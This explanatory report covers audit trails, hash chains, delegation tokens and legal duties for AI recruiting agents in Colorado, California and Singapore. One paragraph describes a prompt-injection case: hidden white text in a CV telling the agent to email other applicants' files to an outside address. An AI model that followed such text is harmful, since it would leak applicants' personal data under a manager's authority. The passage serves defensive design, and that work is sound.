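|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
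| 1 | 1 Sept, 10:30 | None | Dale | Settings page | Instructions, version 4 | None | Agent may reject warehouse applicants rated below 60 | Dale |
| 2 | 3 Nov, 09:14:02 | recruit-07 | Dale | CV reader | CV 5512 | A-3.1 | One warehouse job, March 2021 to May 2022 | Not needed |
| 3 | 09:14:05 | recruit-07 | Dale | Rating service | Facts from entry 2 | A-3.1 | Sent request 88: 14 months, two certificates | Not needed |
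| 4 | 09:14:06 | score-22 | Dale, through recruit-07 | Criteria database | Request 88 | B-2.0 | Criteria version 6: three years' experience | Not needed |
| 5 | 09:14:08 | score-22 | Dale, through recruit-07 | Rating calculator | Request 88, criteria version 6 | B-2.0 | 41 out of 100, including 6 out of 50 for experience | Not needed |
| 6 | 09:14:09 | recruit-07 | Dale | Pass-mark rule | Reply to request 88 | None | 41 is below 60, so reject | Entry 1 |
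| 7 | 09:14:12 | recruit-07 | Dale | Email | Application 5512 | A-3.1 | Rejection sent | Entry 1; nobody read it |
| 8 | 24 Nov, 15:40 | None | Marsh | Case file | Applicant's reply | None | End date corrected, rejection withdrawn | Marsh |

An investigator can find the mistake by comparing entry 2 with the CV, which lists the applicant's warehouse job as current. Entry 3 records that the recruiting agent passed on the wrong figure, and entry 5 shows how much it mattered. The scoring agent worked correctly with the information it received. Dale did not cause the misreading, but entry 1 records who decided that rejections could go out unread. An employer that had only the email and the rating might well have blamed the second supplier.

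Now suppose that the second supplier kept no log, or won't hand it over, so that entries 4 and 5 are missing. The employer can still discover the misread date and reopen the application. But it can't answer these questions:

- Which version of the scoring agent produced the 41? If the employer repeats the rating with a different length of experience, it may be testing a different system.
- Which criteria did the supplier use? It may have applied those for a regional manager.
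- What pulled the rating down? The employer knows what it sent, but not what counted.
- Did the scoring agent use anything else, such as the same person's application to another of the supplier's customers?
- Does the 41 belong to this applicant at all? If the supplier had mixed up two requests, entry 6 would look exactly the same.

The employer was lucky that the mistake happened in its own part of the trail. If the recruiting agent had read the CV correctly and the rating had still been 41, the employer would have had almost nothing to tell the applicant or a regulator.

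### How a hash chain exposes alterations

An employer facing a claim has a motive to alter its log. Someone could change the 14 months in its entries to 68, the correct figure for November 2026, to make the low rating look like the second supplier's fault. A hash chain makes such changes detectable.

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and even a changed comma gives a different one. In a hash chain, the system calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint together:

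*h*ₙ = H(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry, *h*ₙ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. A toy version using three numbers from the trail starts with a fingerprint of 0. For each new number, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number and keeps the last two digits.

1. The first entry is the 14 months of experience. 7 × 0 + 14 gives the fingerprint 14.
2. The second entry is the rating, 41. 7 × 14 + 41 = 139, so the fingerprint is 39.
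3. The third entry is the pass mark, 60. 7 × 39 + 60 = 333, so the fingerprint is 33. The employer sends this last number to an outside auditor.
4. Months later, someone changes the 14 to 68 and recalculates the chain so that it looks consistent. The fingerprints are now 68, 17 and 79.
5. The auditor repeats the calculation from the altered log, gets 79 instead of 33, and knows that someone has changed something.

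The outside copy is essential because whoever controls the whole log can recalculate it after changing an entry. In the toy version, a forger could also adjust the second number to get back to 33. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 prevent this in practice. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a feasible way to find a different entry with the same fingerprint.

Removing an entry from the middle of the log breaks the chain in the same way. But if somebody removes the most recent entries, the remaining chain is still valid, and the auditor will notice only if the missing part includes a fingerprint the auditor already holds. The employer should therefore send fingerprints often, perhaps every hour.

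A hash chain can't reveal events that were never logged or entries that were false from the start. If the recruiting agent had searched for the applicant on social media at 09:14:03, using a browser that wasn't connected to the logging software, entry 3 would still follow entry 2 and every fingerprint would match. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) makes the same point about digital signatures. A valid signature shows who produced a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is complete or true.

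A second record that the agent doesn't control can reveal events missing from the log. Kainan and Hershman describe placing a proxy between the agent and its tools to record whatever passes through it. A simpler check is to compare totals. If the email server sent 412 rejections in November and the audit trail contains 409, three are missing from the trail and need to be traced.

### When nobody holds the whole record

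The employer's log and the second supplier's log can both be intact and still leave gaps between them. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, argues that systems of several agents break up the decision, the evidence for it and the responsibility for it. He compares four types of decision system against six things a record should cover: the decision's context, its logic, its boundary with other systems, indicators of its quality, any human override, and its timing. A system of fixed rules supplies five of the six by the way it works, while a system of agents fully supplies none.

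He reached his conclusion by analysis rather than by measuring real systems, using a framework he designed himself. The score of zero also seems harsh, since the worked trail has reliable times and a clear record of Marsh's correction. But that trail assumes that two companies cooperate, though they may use different formats and delete their logs on different dates. Solozobov finds such gaps even inside one organisation, where a statistical model and the rule that acts on its score may log to separate systems. To judge a borderline case later, an investigator needs the score, the threshold and the reason for the threshold.

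Reviewers can miss a violation even when every agent has a complete log. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of a financial institution that must keep its advisers' confidential information away from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then gives a task to a trading agent. The trading agent's answer contains related information, which the advisory agent now holds alongside the confidential data. Each agent stayed within its own permissions, so a reviewer can see the breach only by reading both logs together.

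One proposal is a policy engine that runs outside the agents, tracks all their actions, and checks each new action against that history before it happens. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments. It works best inside a single organisation, because the organisation's policy engine can't monitor what happens on an outside supplier's servers.

Kainan and Hershman propose organising the evidence by outcome. Each agent's session produces a log, and when the work is finished, the system creates a signed statement that names the outcome and lists the fingerprints of all the session logs that contributed to it. They designed this for software development, where the outcome is a change to the code, but also mention support cases. In recruitment, the statement could use the application number to identify the outcome. A checkpoint could then hold back the rejection email until the statement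 was complete.

Kainan and Hershman's list of fields is sensible but a little too lenient for hiring. The statement must name an accountable owner, but it need not name the language model or link to the session that started the current one. Without these two fields, an investigator could not tell which model had misread the date or which agent had asked for the rating. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells tools to software developers, and they do not report how their system performs in use.

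*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends tracking two paths. The first shows how authority passed from a person to an agent and onwards, in the example from Dale to the recruiting agent and then to the scoring agent. The second shows where information came from and where it went. The wrong date came from the CV reader and went to the scoring agent, which returned a low rating that ended up in an email. An investigator who traced only the authority would reach Dale without learning what had gone wrong.

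The contract could require the supplier to keep its log entries for a fixed period and produce them on request, since no technical design can make an unwilling supplier hand them over. It would be simpler for the scoring agent to return its model version, criteria and the points for each factor with every rating. The employer's own log would then contain most of entries 4 and 5, even if the supplier later went out of business.

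The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes traceable identity and auditability among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It describes multi-agent systems and agent supply chains as areas of ongoing research, so an employer that buys agents from two suppliers can't yet expect a ready-made solution.

### Acting on somebody's behalf

The trail can record "Dale, through recruit-07" only if the system can distinguish the agent from Dale. But the quickest way to connect an agent to a company's systems is to let it log in as an employee. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in, told NIST that this has become normal, although it amounts to giving another person your password. Members of its group had seen it at private equity firms. If the agent uses Dale's account, the log records that Dale sent the rejection at 09:14:12,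 even though the agent sent it. Investigators can't tell the agent's actions from Dale's, and Dale can't prove which ones were the agent's.

NIST's February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), consists mostly of questions. NIST asks how a system should handle an agent that acts "on behalf of" a person, and how it can link the agent's identity to that person's so that nobody can later deny having authorised an action. It also asks how agents can keep tamper-proof logs of their actions that others can verify, and how to give an agent no more access than it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need.

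Part of the answer already exists in OAuth, a widely used standard for granting limited access to online services. Instead of a password, the agent receives a token, a digital pass that lists what its holder may do. With tokens, the delegation chain in the recruitment example could work like this:

1. Dale's own account can open every personnel file, change salaries and send email.
2. Dale authorises the recruiting agent, which has its own identity. Its token lets it read warehouse applications and send rejections, and it expires at the end of the day.
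3. The recruiting agent needs a rating. It obtains a narrower token for the scoring agent, which can read only the facts for request 88 and expires after a minute.
4. Each token names the agent that holds it and the person at the start of the chain, and each system copies both names into its log.

Each agent in the chain should have no more authority than whoever delegated to it. If *A*₀ is the set of things Dale may do, *A*₁ what the recruiting agent may do for Dale, and *A*₂ what the scoring agent may do, then *A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ ⊆ *A*₀. If the recruiting agent isn't allowed to change salaries, the scoring agent can't change them either, even though Dale can.

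The concept paper discusses how a person delegates authority to an agent, but not how one agent delegates it to another. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August blog post based on the public comments, addresses delegation between agents. It points to draft specifications for "transaction tokens", which would carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents and narrow it at each step. The post also warns against permanent access keys, because a key works for whoever holds it and does not identify the holder. It calls for agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them. Singapore's framework for agents has its own identity rules.

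NIST is cautious about using human approval to fill the gaps. It compares an agent that keeps asking for permission to attackers who send login requests until the victim presses "allow". A log of approvals given this way would appear to show accountability even if nobody had considered the requests. One alternative NIST mentions is a "flight plan", which a person approves once before the agent starts. This suits a predictable task such as screening CVs better than one where the agent has to improvise.

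The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference talk planned for November. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Booth (2026) continued the blog series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, reports on its web page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* that a summary of the comments is out and that it now takes feedback on a rolling basis. (The page writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper wrote "AI".) A demonstration project is planned, but the centre has yet to draft a description of it. For now, companies that deploy agents therefore have useful advice from NIST but no finished guide to follow.

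The first project will also cover only agents inside an enterprise. Booth and colleagues say later work could address external agents from untrusted sources. These cases are harder because a company that receives a message from an unknown agent has no control over how that agent identifies itself.

Even good tokens can't show that an agent did what its user wanted. Suppose an applicant hides an instruction in white text at the bottom of a CV, telling the agent to email the other candidates' applications to an outside address. The recruiting agent is allowed to read applications and send emails, so it could pass every permission check, and Dale would appear in the log as the person who authorised the leak. Surapani and colleagues treat this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, as a way round authorisation, because the agent uses the user's authority to follow text from an untrusted document.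 The log would show that Dale wasn't to blame only if it also recorded that the instruction came from the CV. The employer could prevent this particular attack by letting the email tool write only to the applicant whose file is open.

### Logs full of personal data

Kainan and Hershman want session logs to be as complete as possible, including every prompt, the agent's written reasoning, and the input and output of every tool. This rarely harms anyone when the agent writes code, but a recruiting agent's logs would hold a second copy of every CV, along with the agent's guesses, such as that an employment gap was due to illness. Full logs are also a security risk because, as NIST notes, companies often leave access keys and tokens unprotected in logs.

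The GDPR limits how long organisations may keep personal data and gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased. However, erasing a log entry breaks a hash chain. The log also contains data about staff, such as the time Marsh spends on each case. This could help prove that human review was meaningful, but it also lets the employer monitor how fast Marsh works.

Some of this conflict disappears if the log refers to personal data without containing it. The example audit trail lists "CV 5512" in the input column, while the CV is stored separately with tighter access. The log can hold a fingerprint of the CV, which makes it possible to check that nobody has swapped the file. If the employer deletes the CV, the chain remains intact.

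A fingerprint can reveal data that has few possible values. An applicant's experience in months, for example, has only a few hundred, so anyone could calculate the fingerprint of each and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the data before calculating the fingerprint, and to delete that number together with the data. Alternatively, the employer can encrypt each applicant's entries with a separate key and build the chain from the encrypted text. It can then erase the entries by destroying the key and any backup copies of it.

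The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 deals with the conflict mainly through rules on storage and access. According to VDE's summary, organisations should keep logs long term only if they need them for legal or regulatory purposes, and should define who may read, write or delete them. A third party may receive logs only if it has permission and can keep them secure and delete them when it no longer needs them. An employer could include the same conditions in its contract with the second supplier.

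Organisations can also vary how much they record. Solozobov describes three levels: a light record with only the required fields, a sampled record with some of the logic and context, and a full record. Light records may be enough for an agent that schedules interviews. Sampling is a poor choice for rejections because the employer can't know in advance which applicants will complain, and the sample may not include them.

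For rejections, the agent's written reasoning is the best part of the log to delete early. It takes up the most space, contains the most speculation about people and may not describe how the agent reached its decision. It can still help engineers investigate a malfunction, so keeping it for a few weeks is easier to justify than not keeping it at all. The extracted facts, the request, the rating and the version numbers take up a few lines per applicant, and the employer should keep them for as long as someone can still bring a claim. The employer has to keep the CV for the same period, because without it nobody could find the wrong date in entry 2.

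## Colorado and California: notice, explanation and human review from January 2027

From 1 January 2027, an employer in Colorado whose AI agent rejects a job applicant will have 30 days to tell the applicant what part the software played. The duty comes from a May 2026 statute, which replaced a more ambitious one that never took effect. California's regulations on automated decisions start to apply on the same day. The EU's rules for high-risk systems start to apply eleven months later.

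### The law Colorado never used

Senate Bill 24-205, which Colorado passed in 2024, would have required developers ("providers" in EU law) and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI systems. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes it as the most comprehensive AI law in the country. Employers would have had to run risk management programmes, review their systems every year and write assessments of how each system might harm people and what they were doing about it.

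Technology companies complained about the law's cost and its effect on innovation. StateScoop reported that legislators voted in August 2025 to postpone its start from February to June 2026. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the law, and the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. The bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that a replacement, SB 26-189, was introduced in the Senate on 1 May. It passed by 34 votes to 1 there and 57 to 6 in the House, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

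The new Act omits the duty of care, risk programmes and impact assessments, as Davis Polk points out in *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* (2026). Most of the Act's duties concern individual decisions instead.

### When software "materially influences" a decision

The Act applies to technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one about a person's job, education, home, loan, insurance or health care. *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) defines this as output that is more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor in the decision and that affects the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending people. In the recruitment example, the applicant's rating of 41 meets both conditions because the employer's agent rejects everyone below 60.

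The Act excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. If the employer dropped the rating and had software summarise each CV for a recruiter instead, the summary could still wrongly give fourteen months of experience. If the recruiter relied on it, the applicant would lose the job because of the same misread date, but the employer might not have to tell them that software was involved.

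The case is harder when a recruiter sees the rating and also reads the CV. The *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) from the Colorado Department of Law, which the state's attorney general heads, offers two standards for deciding when an output is too minor to count. Standard 1 excludes an output only if its impact was trivial or incidental. Standard 2 also excludes an output that was not a "substantial factor" in the decision. An output may fall into this second group when independent information played a significantly larger role.

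Both standards presume material influence if the decision-maker saw a score about the person and the outcome was consistent with it. Under Standard 1, an employer might rebut this presumption by showing that the recruiter recorded an independent judgement before seeing the score. Under Standard 2, it could show that a knowledgeable recruiter with the authority to decide had independently reviewed substantial other information. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), the Act is easier to avoid under Standard 2.

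The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business federation, asked for Standard 2, and the department adopted it in a revised draft of 6 October. The Chamber still objects to the presumption. Crenshaw (2026) writes on its behalf, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that it confuses correlation with causation, because a recruiter may independently agree with the software. This is true, but the employer can rebut the presumption, and only the employer has the evidence to do so. The applicant cannot know whether the recruiter would have rejected them without seeing the 41.

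Standard 2 has a different weakness. A recruiter who sees a low rating first may read the whole CV looking for reasons to agree with it. The employer could then prove that a competent person reviewed a lot of other information, even if the rating had influenced how they read it. A judgement recorded before the recruiter opens the rating, as Standard 1 suggests, is much better evidence of independence.

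### A rejection on 15 January 2027

Suppose the warehouse applicant lives in Colorado, receives the rejection on 15 January and writes to the employer on 1 March to ask for details, a correction and a human review. The timetable below combines the Act with the draft rules of August 2026.

| Date | What the employer must do | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent screens applications | Post a clear notice, such as one beside the application form, that it uses the software, with instructions for getting more information | Act |
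| By 14 February | Describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, explain how to request details, and explain the applicant's rights | Act |
| By 14 February | Include the main reasons for the rejection, the applicant's score and the data behind it | August draft |
| By 11 March | Confirm that it has received the request for human review and explain how it will handle it | August draft |
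| By 15 March | Send the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used | Act; deadline from the August draft |
| By 15 April | Respond to the request for correction, finish the review and send the result | Act; deadline from the August draft |
| Until at least 15 January 2030 | Keep the records reasonably necessary to show that it complied | Act |

The employer must send the account by 14 February even if the applicant doesn't ask for it. Applicants can also demand an explanation under the GDPR, but many people who receive an ordinary rejection won't think to ask.

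Three years is a more realistic period for keeping records than the AI Act's minimum of six months. But the Colorado Act is vague about what the records should contain. They "may include" version identifiers, changelogs and documents about changes made to reduce risks. The employer should also keep the facts that an agent extracted from a CV, which the Act doesn't mention. If a reviewer confirms the rejection in April, that may count as a new decision, so it would be safer to keep the file until April 2030.

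### What the applicant must learn

The Act itself requires the employer to describe the decision and the software's role in it, but doesn't expressly require reasons. "Our system scored your application and we relied on the score" might be enough.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the August draft, would add a requirement that the employer's letter give specific reasons. "Credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough, but a reference to internal standards or policies would be too vague. The employer would also have to disclose any factor that led to automatic rejection. If the software inferred something about the applicant, the letter would have to identify both the inference and the data behind it. For example, if an agent marked an applicant down because it inferred an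 illness from a gap in their CV, the employer would have to disclose that inference in the letter.

The employer would break the rules if it couldn't accurately explain the main reasons the software influenced the decision. This is close to the requirement in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling to explain the procedure actually applied. This part of the draft should worry users of language models most, because they can't rely on a model's explanation of its own output.

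The good letter from the GDPR example would need only modest changes. For Colorado, the employer would have to add a link to details of the software and explain the rights to data, correction and review.

Crenshaw objects to two of the disclosures that the October draft retains. On request, the employer would have to name every source of personal data, including any data broker and the broker's own source. Crenshaw calls this infeasible for companies with many suppliers and would prefer categories such as "public records". But a category doesn't tell the applicant whom to ask for a correction. Crenshaw's proposal to limit the employer's duty to its direct source is stronger, although the applicant might then have to trace the data from one company to the next.

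Crenshaw's other objection is that people could use their scores to work out how a model operates and then cheat it. That is a real danger in fraud detection, but a rejected applicant learns little about a model from one score of 41. A supplier that scores applicants for thousands of employers has more reason to worry, because those applicants can compare their scores.

### Correcting the file and reviewing the decision

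The applicant can have the wrong employment date corrected, but not the rating, because the Act exempts opinions, predictions and scores from correction. But the August draft requires the employer to repeat the decision with the right data and send the applicant the result. In this case, the low rating should disappear once the software has the right date.

Human review helps when the data are right but the decision still seems wrong. The Act requires a trained reviewer who can overturn the decision, considers the relevant primary evidence, and doesn't default to the software's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the main factors behind that output. The August draft adds that, where feasible, the reviewer must not have made the original decision or work under the person who did. Management must not steer or punish the reviewer, and no automated decision-making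 technology may assist in the review.

The employer would have to record the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, the evidence available and a written reason for the result. Uber had no comparable evidence about its reviewers when it lost its court case in Amsterdam.

One of the draft's examples undermines the review, though. A shop refuses someone a store credit card, and the reviewer checks only that the software worked properly and that the person's credit score was below the threshold. Under the draft, this is enough, even though the reviewer hasn't looked at the underlying evidence. By the same logic, a recruiter could complete a review just by confirming that 41 is less than 60. This is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines meaningful review as considering primary evidence, such as the CV.

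Employers must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft lists factors such as the harm to the person, the cost and the employer's size, and puts the burden of proof on the employer. It presumes that a review is reasonable when the decision severely and irreversibly denies a basic human need. The draft's examples treat housing as such a need but don't settle whether a job is one. An employer only has to review the rejections that people challenge, though one that receives 50,000 applications for 20 jobs will probably argue that it can't review every rejection by hand.

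Delay is a bigger problem in hiring. The draft would require the employer to suspend an adverse outcome during the review "where possible", but few employers will hold a warehouse manager's job open from January to April. An applicant who wins the review may receive an apology and an invitation to apply again. The remedy works better for a closed bank account because the bank can reopen it.

### What the supplier owes, and who pays

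A developer must give each deployer a description of the system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, along with instructions for use and human review. It must also notify deployers of significant updates and give them the information they reasonably need to write to people after an adverse outcome. If it withholds something as a trade secret, it must say so. These duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured or sold the system for consequential decisions.

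The August draft would require a company that builds a screening product on another company's language model to obtain any documents the model's developer had produced under the Act and pass them on. However, the Act doesn't treat a company as a developer if it has no actual knowledge that somebody has built its component into such a product, so the maker of a general-purpose model may have produced no documents to pass on.

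The Act also doesn't directly address suppliers that run the software for the deployer, such as the maker of the scoring agent. In August the department was still asking who should write to applicants when a staffing agency operates the system and an employer relies on its output. The safest arrangement is a contract that says which of them will write, because otherwise each may assume the other has done so.

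In discrimination claims under Colorado law, the Act requires courts to decide how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer. California's AB 316 leaves that question open. Suppose the scoring agent unlawfully disadvantages older applicants, and that its maker ignored test results showing this while the employer ignored complaints. A court might put 70% of the fault on the maker and 30% on the employer. The maker would not be liable if it had never intended, documented or sold the product for the use the employer made of it.

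The Act voids any contract clause that makes either company pay for the other's share of the discrimination. Companies can still insure themselves, and a developer that has supplied the required documents can still protect itself against uses it never intended. Colorado has removed some of the contractual freedom that the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised, but only for discrimination claims.

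### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

An applicant who never receives the letter can't sue for it under the Act. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, by treating a breach as a deceptive trade practice. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give the company 60 days to fix a breach that can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. An employer that has never sent a letter might therefore avoid enforcement by sending them late. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the department in the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming the Act would require the equivalent of 0.4 extra full-time staff.

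The attorney general must adopt rules on the letters, corrections and reviews by 1 January 2027, but had apparently not published a final version by early December. Davis Polk says the Act takes effect only if the rules are ready, but the enacted text contains no such condition. If the rules are late, the employer will still have to write to rejected applicants within 30 days, but will be less certain what to write.

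Business groups told a hearing on 26 October that they needed more time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The department has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw replies that this promise doesn't bind the department and asks for at least twelve months after the final rules. A delay would be reasonable for the more complex requirements, such as training reviewers, but an employer that already sends rejection emails doesn't need a year to add that software was used in the decision.

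Consumer groups have the opposite worry. In a joint comment, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the draft a positive step but warned that deployers could use some of its provisions to evade responsibility. The department's choice of Standard 2 partly supports this concern, because an employer that rebuts the presumption does not have to give the applicant a letter or a review.

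It is unclear whether the attorney general can enforce the Act in January. In xAI's case against the 2024 law, a magistrate judge granted a joint request on 27 April to pause enforcement. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) treats the pause as covering the law generally, not just xAI. Baker McKenzie says the pause will last until both the attorney general has issued rules under the 2024 law or any successor and the court has ruled on xAI's planned request for an injunction.

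Law firm and press accounts differ on xAI's filing deadline. HR Dive reported that xAI had 28 days from the adoption of either new rules or a replacement law, which would have meant 11 June. Squire Patton Boggs' wording suggests that the 28 days start only when final rules are adopted. On that reading, rules adopted on 31 December would give xAI until 28 January to file, and the pause could last for months after that. During the pause, employers would still have to comply with the Act, but nobody could enforce it, because applicants can't sue under it.

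The new Act gives xAI fewer grounds for a challenge because it drops the discrimination provisions. xAI's main complaint was that these would force developers to alter their models' output to suit the state's views. But Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists other claims, including that the 2024 law was too vague and burdened trade between states. xAI could try to adapt these claims to challenge the phrase "materially influence" and the required letters.

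### California's narrower rules

California's regulations implement the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law, and cover fewer companies and systems than Colorado's Act. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* (2026) that many systems may fall outside the regulations simply because the privacy law covers only certain businesses.

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
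| Who must comply | Anyone doing business in the state who deploys the software, whatever their size, with exemptions for some insurers and health providers among others | For-profit businesses with annual revenue above a threshold of just under $27 million, or that trade in or share personal data on a large scale |
| How human involvement takes a system outside the rules | It must leave the output with only a minor influence on the decision | A person who understands the output must analyse it with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision |
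| Before use | A public notice that the company uses the software | A notice of the purpose, how the system works, which categories of data affect its output, and people's rights |
| After a decision | An account within 30 days of an adverse outcome, without a request | An explanation of the system's logic and how the business used its output, on request |
| Human alternative | Review on request, where commercially reasonable | A right to opt out of the automated decision, unless an exception applies |
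| Assessment of the whole system | None | A privacy risk assessment |

California's regulations apply when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Colorado's threshold is much lower, and the technology trade association CCIA urged the state to raise it in its *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026). Suppose a recruiter reads every CV alongside an AI system's rating of it before deciding. California's regulations do not cover the system if the recruiter understands the rating and can overrule it. Colorado's Act presumptively applies whenever the recruiter's decision agrees with the rating.

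Standard 2 brings the two states' rules closer. A Colorado employer could rebut the presumption with evidence of independent analysis, knowledge and authority, which is almost what California requires. The main difference is that Colorado would also consider how much the rating mattered compared with everything else.

Unlike Colorado, which gives people a right to a review, California gives them a right to opt out, but employers can usually avoid offering it. They can instead offer an appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision. In hiring, they don't have to offer either an opt-out or an appeal if the system assesses applicants' ability to do the job, works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

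California's regulations cover work as an independent contractor, whereas Colorado's employment rules apply only to work that creates or may create an employer–employee relationship. If Uber treated its drivers as contractors in both states and software deactivated their accounts, the drivers in California could be covered, but those in Colorado probably wouldn't be.

### One decision or all of them

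PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the new Colorado law shifts attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes. There is a good case for this shift. A letter about one rejection gives the applicant facts they know better than anyone else, such as whether they still work at the warehouse. An impact assessment written a year earlier would probably not mention the applicant's employment dates. The employer would also have written the assessment itself, and might have filed it without changing anything. The 2024 law never took effect, so there is no evidence of how well its assessments would have worked.

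The Act deals with outcomes one at a time, but discrimination often shows up only when outcomes are compared across groups. Suppose an agent screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications, and passes 30% of the men and 24% of the women. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The 760 rejected women could each receive an accurate letter with a score and a specific reason, and none of them could see the gap. The employer could find it in minutes by comparing the two percentages, but the Act doesn't require this comparison. Existing discrimination law may give the women a claim if they learn of the gap.

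The duties that Colorado dropped would have been more useful here, even if some of the paperwork was excessive. Colorado could have dropped the general programmes that companies found burdensome and kept a narrow duty to compare results between groups, similar to the bias audits that New York City already requires for some hiring tools. California's risk assessments are broader, but they focus on privacy, and a company can avoid them for hiring decisions by putting a capable recruiter in charge of each decision.

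Ordinary errors can also affect many people. The warehouse applicant's review might reveal that the agent treats every current job as if it had ended. The August draft would require the employer to reconsider the application of the person who complained, but not to look for other applicants affected by the same error.

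## Singapore's framework for AI agents: dividing responsibility inside and outside the firm

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* offers voluntary guidance on who in a company should make which decisions about an agent, and on how to check that the people supervising the agent are paying attention. Most laws on automated decisions set out what a company must do but let the company choose which of its staff will do it.

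Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, launched the framework in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it a "living document". IMDA used feedback from more than 60 companies to write version 1.5, which it published on 20 May and updated on 5 June.

The most useful additions concern automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has worked reliably. IMDA now suggests measuring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take. It also distinguishes companies that supply a platform for agents from those that build the finished system, and counts complexity and outside suppliers as risk factors. It now recommends a review when, for example, a company updates an agent's model, because a small change to one agent can disrupt others.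 IMDA also added 15 case studies, nearly all from organisations describing their own systems.

The framework has four parts. The last column applies them to the recruitment example.

| Part | IMDA's advice | For the recruiting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and limit the risks | Judge how likely and how serious a failure would be, then restrict the agent's tools, data and autonomy | Let it read job applications but not personnel files |
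| Make people accountable | Divide up the responsibilities and decide which actions need approval | Name the manager who decides whether rejections can go out unread |
| Use technical controls | Test the agent, introduce it gradually and monitor it | Run it several times on old applications, then start with one vacancy |
| Help users act responsibly | Tell people what the agent can do and whom to contact, and train staff who work with it | Have recruiters screen some CVs themselves so that they keep the skill |

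IMDA's advice on informing people is for users. An applicant who only receives an email from the agent may not count as a user, and IMDA does not recommend giving such an applicant reasons for the decision.

### Who decides what inside the firm

IMDA divides the work among four groups. It offers the division only as an illustration, because companies differ in structure.

| Group | Members | Main responsibilities |
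|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers | Board members, executives, heads of department | Set goals for using agents; decide which uses to permit and what data agents may reach; set the rules for managing risk and escalating problems |
| Product teams | Product managers, designers, engineers | Define what the agent must do; build, test and monitor it; teach people to use it responsibly |
| Cybersecurity teams | Security chiefs and specialists | Set minimum safeguards; look for ways to attack the agent and test its defences regularly |
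| Users | Employees who rely on the agent's output | Follow the usage policies; attend training; report faults promptly |

Under IMDA's division, the product team's tests should have caught the misread date that led to the 3 November rejection. Dale, the recruitment manager, is responsible for letting rejections go out unread. If Marsh, the recruiter, had noticed the same fault in an earlier case, Marsh should have reported it. But none of the four groups is assigned to check that the agent complies with the law or to reply to applicants, so the employer would have to add both tasks.

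PwC Singapore, part of the international accounting and consulting network, shows how a company might adapt the list. It built a system of three agents that drafts research and analysis sections for internal reports. A user picks the sections, and the agents find the information, combine it and write a draft in seconds, following PwC's standard templates. PwC divides responsibility for the system among four roles:

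- The use case owner confirms that the system meets a real business need and suits its purpose. This person remains accountable for its responsible use and for making sure that people oversee it.
- The Technology Risk Management Team helps to assess the risks and advises on controls, such as which data sources the agents may use.
- The AI Factory, PwC's development team, chooses the model, writes the prompts, builds the safeguards and manages updates.
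- The users and subject specialists check each draft for accuracy and completeness, and approve it before anyone relies on it.

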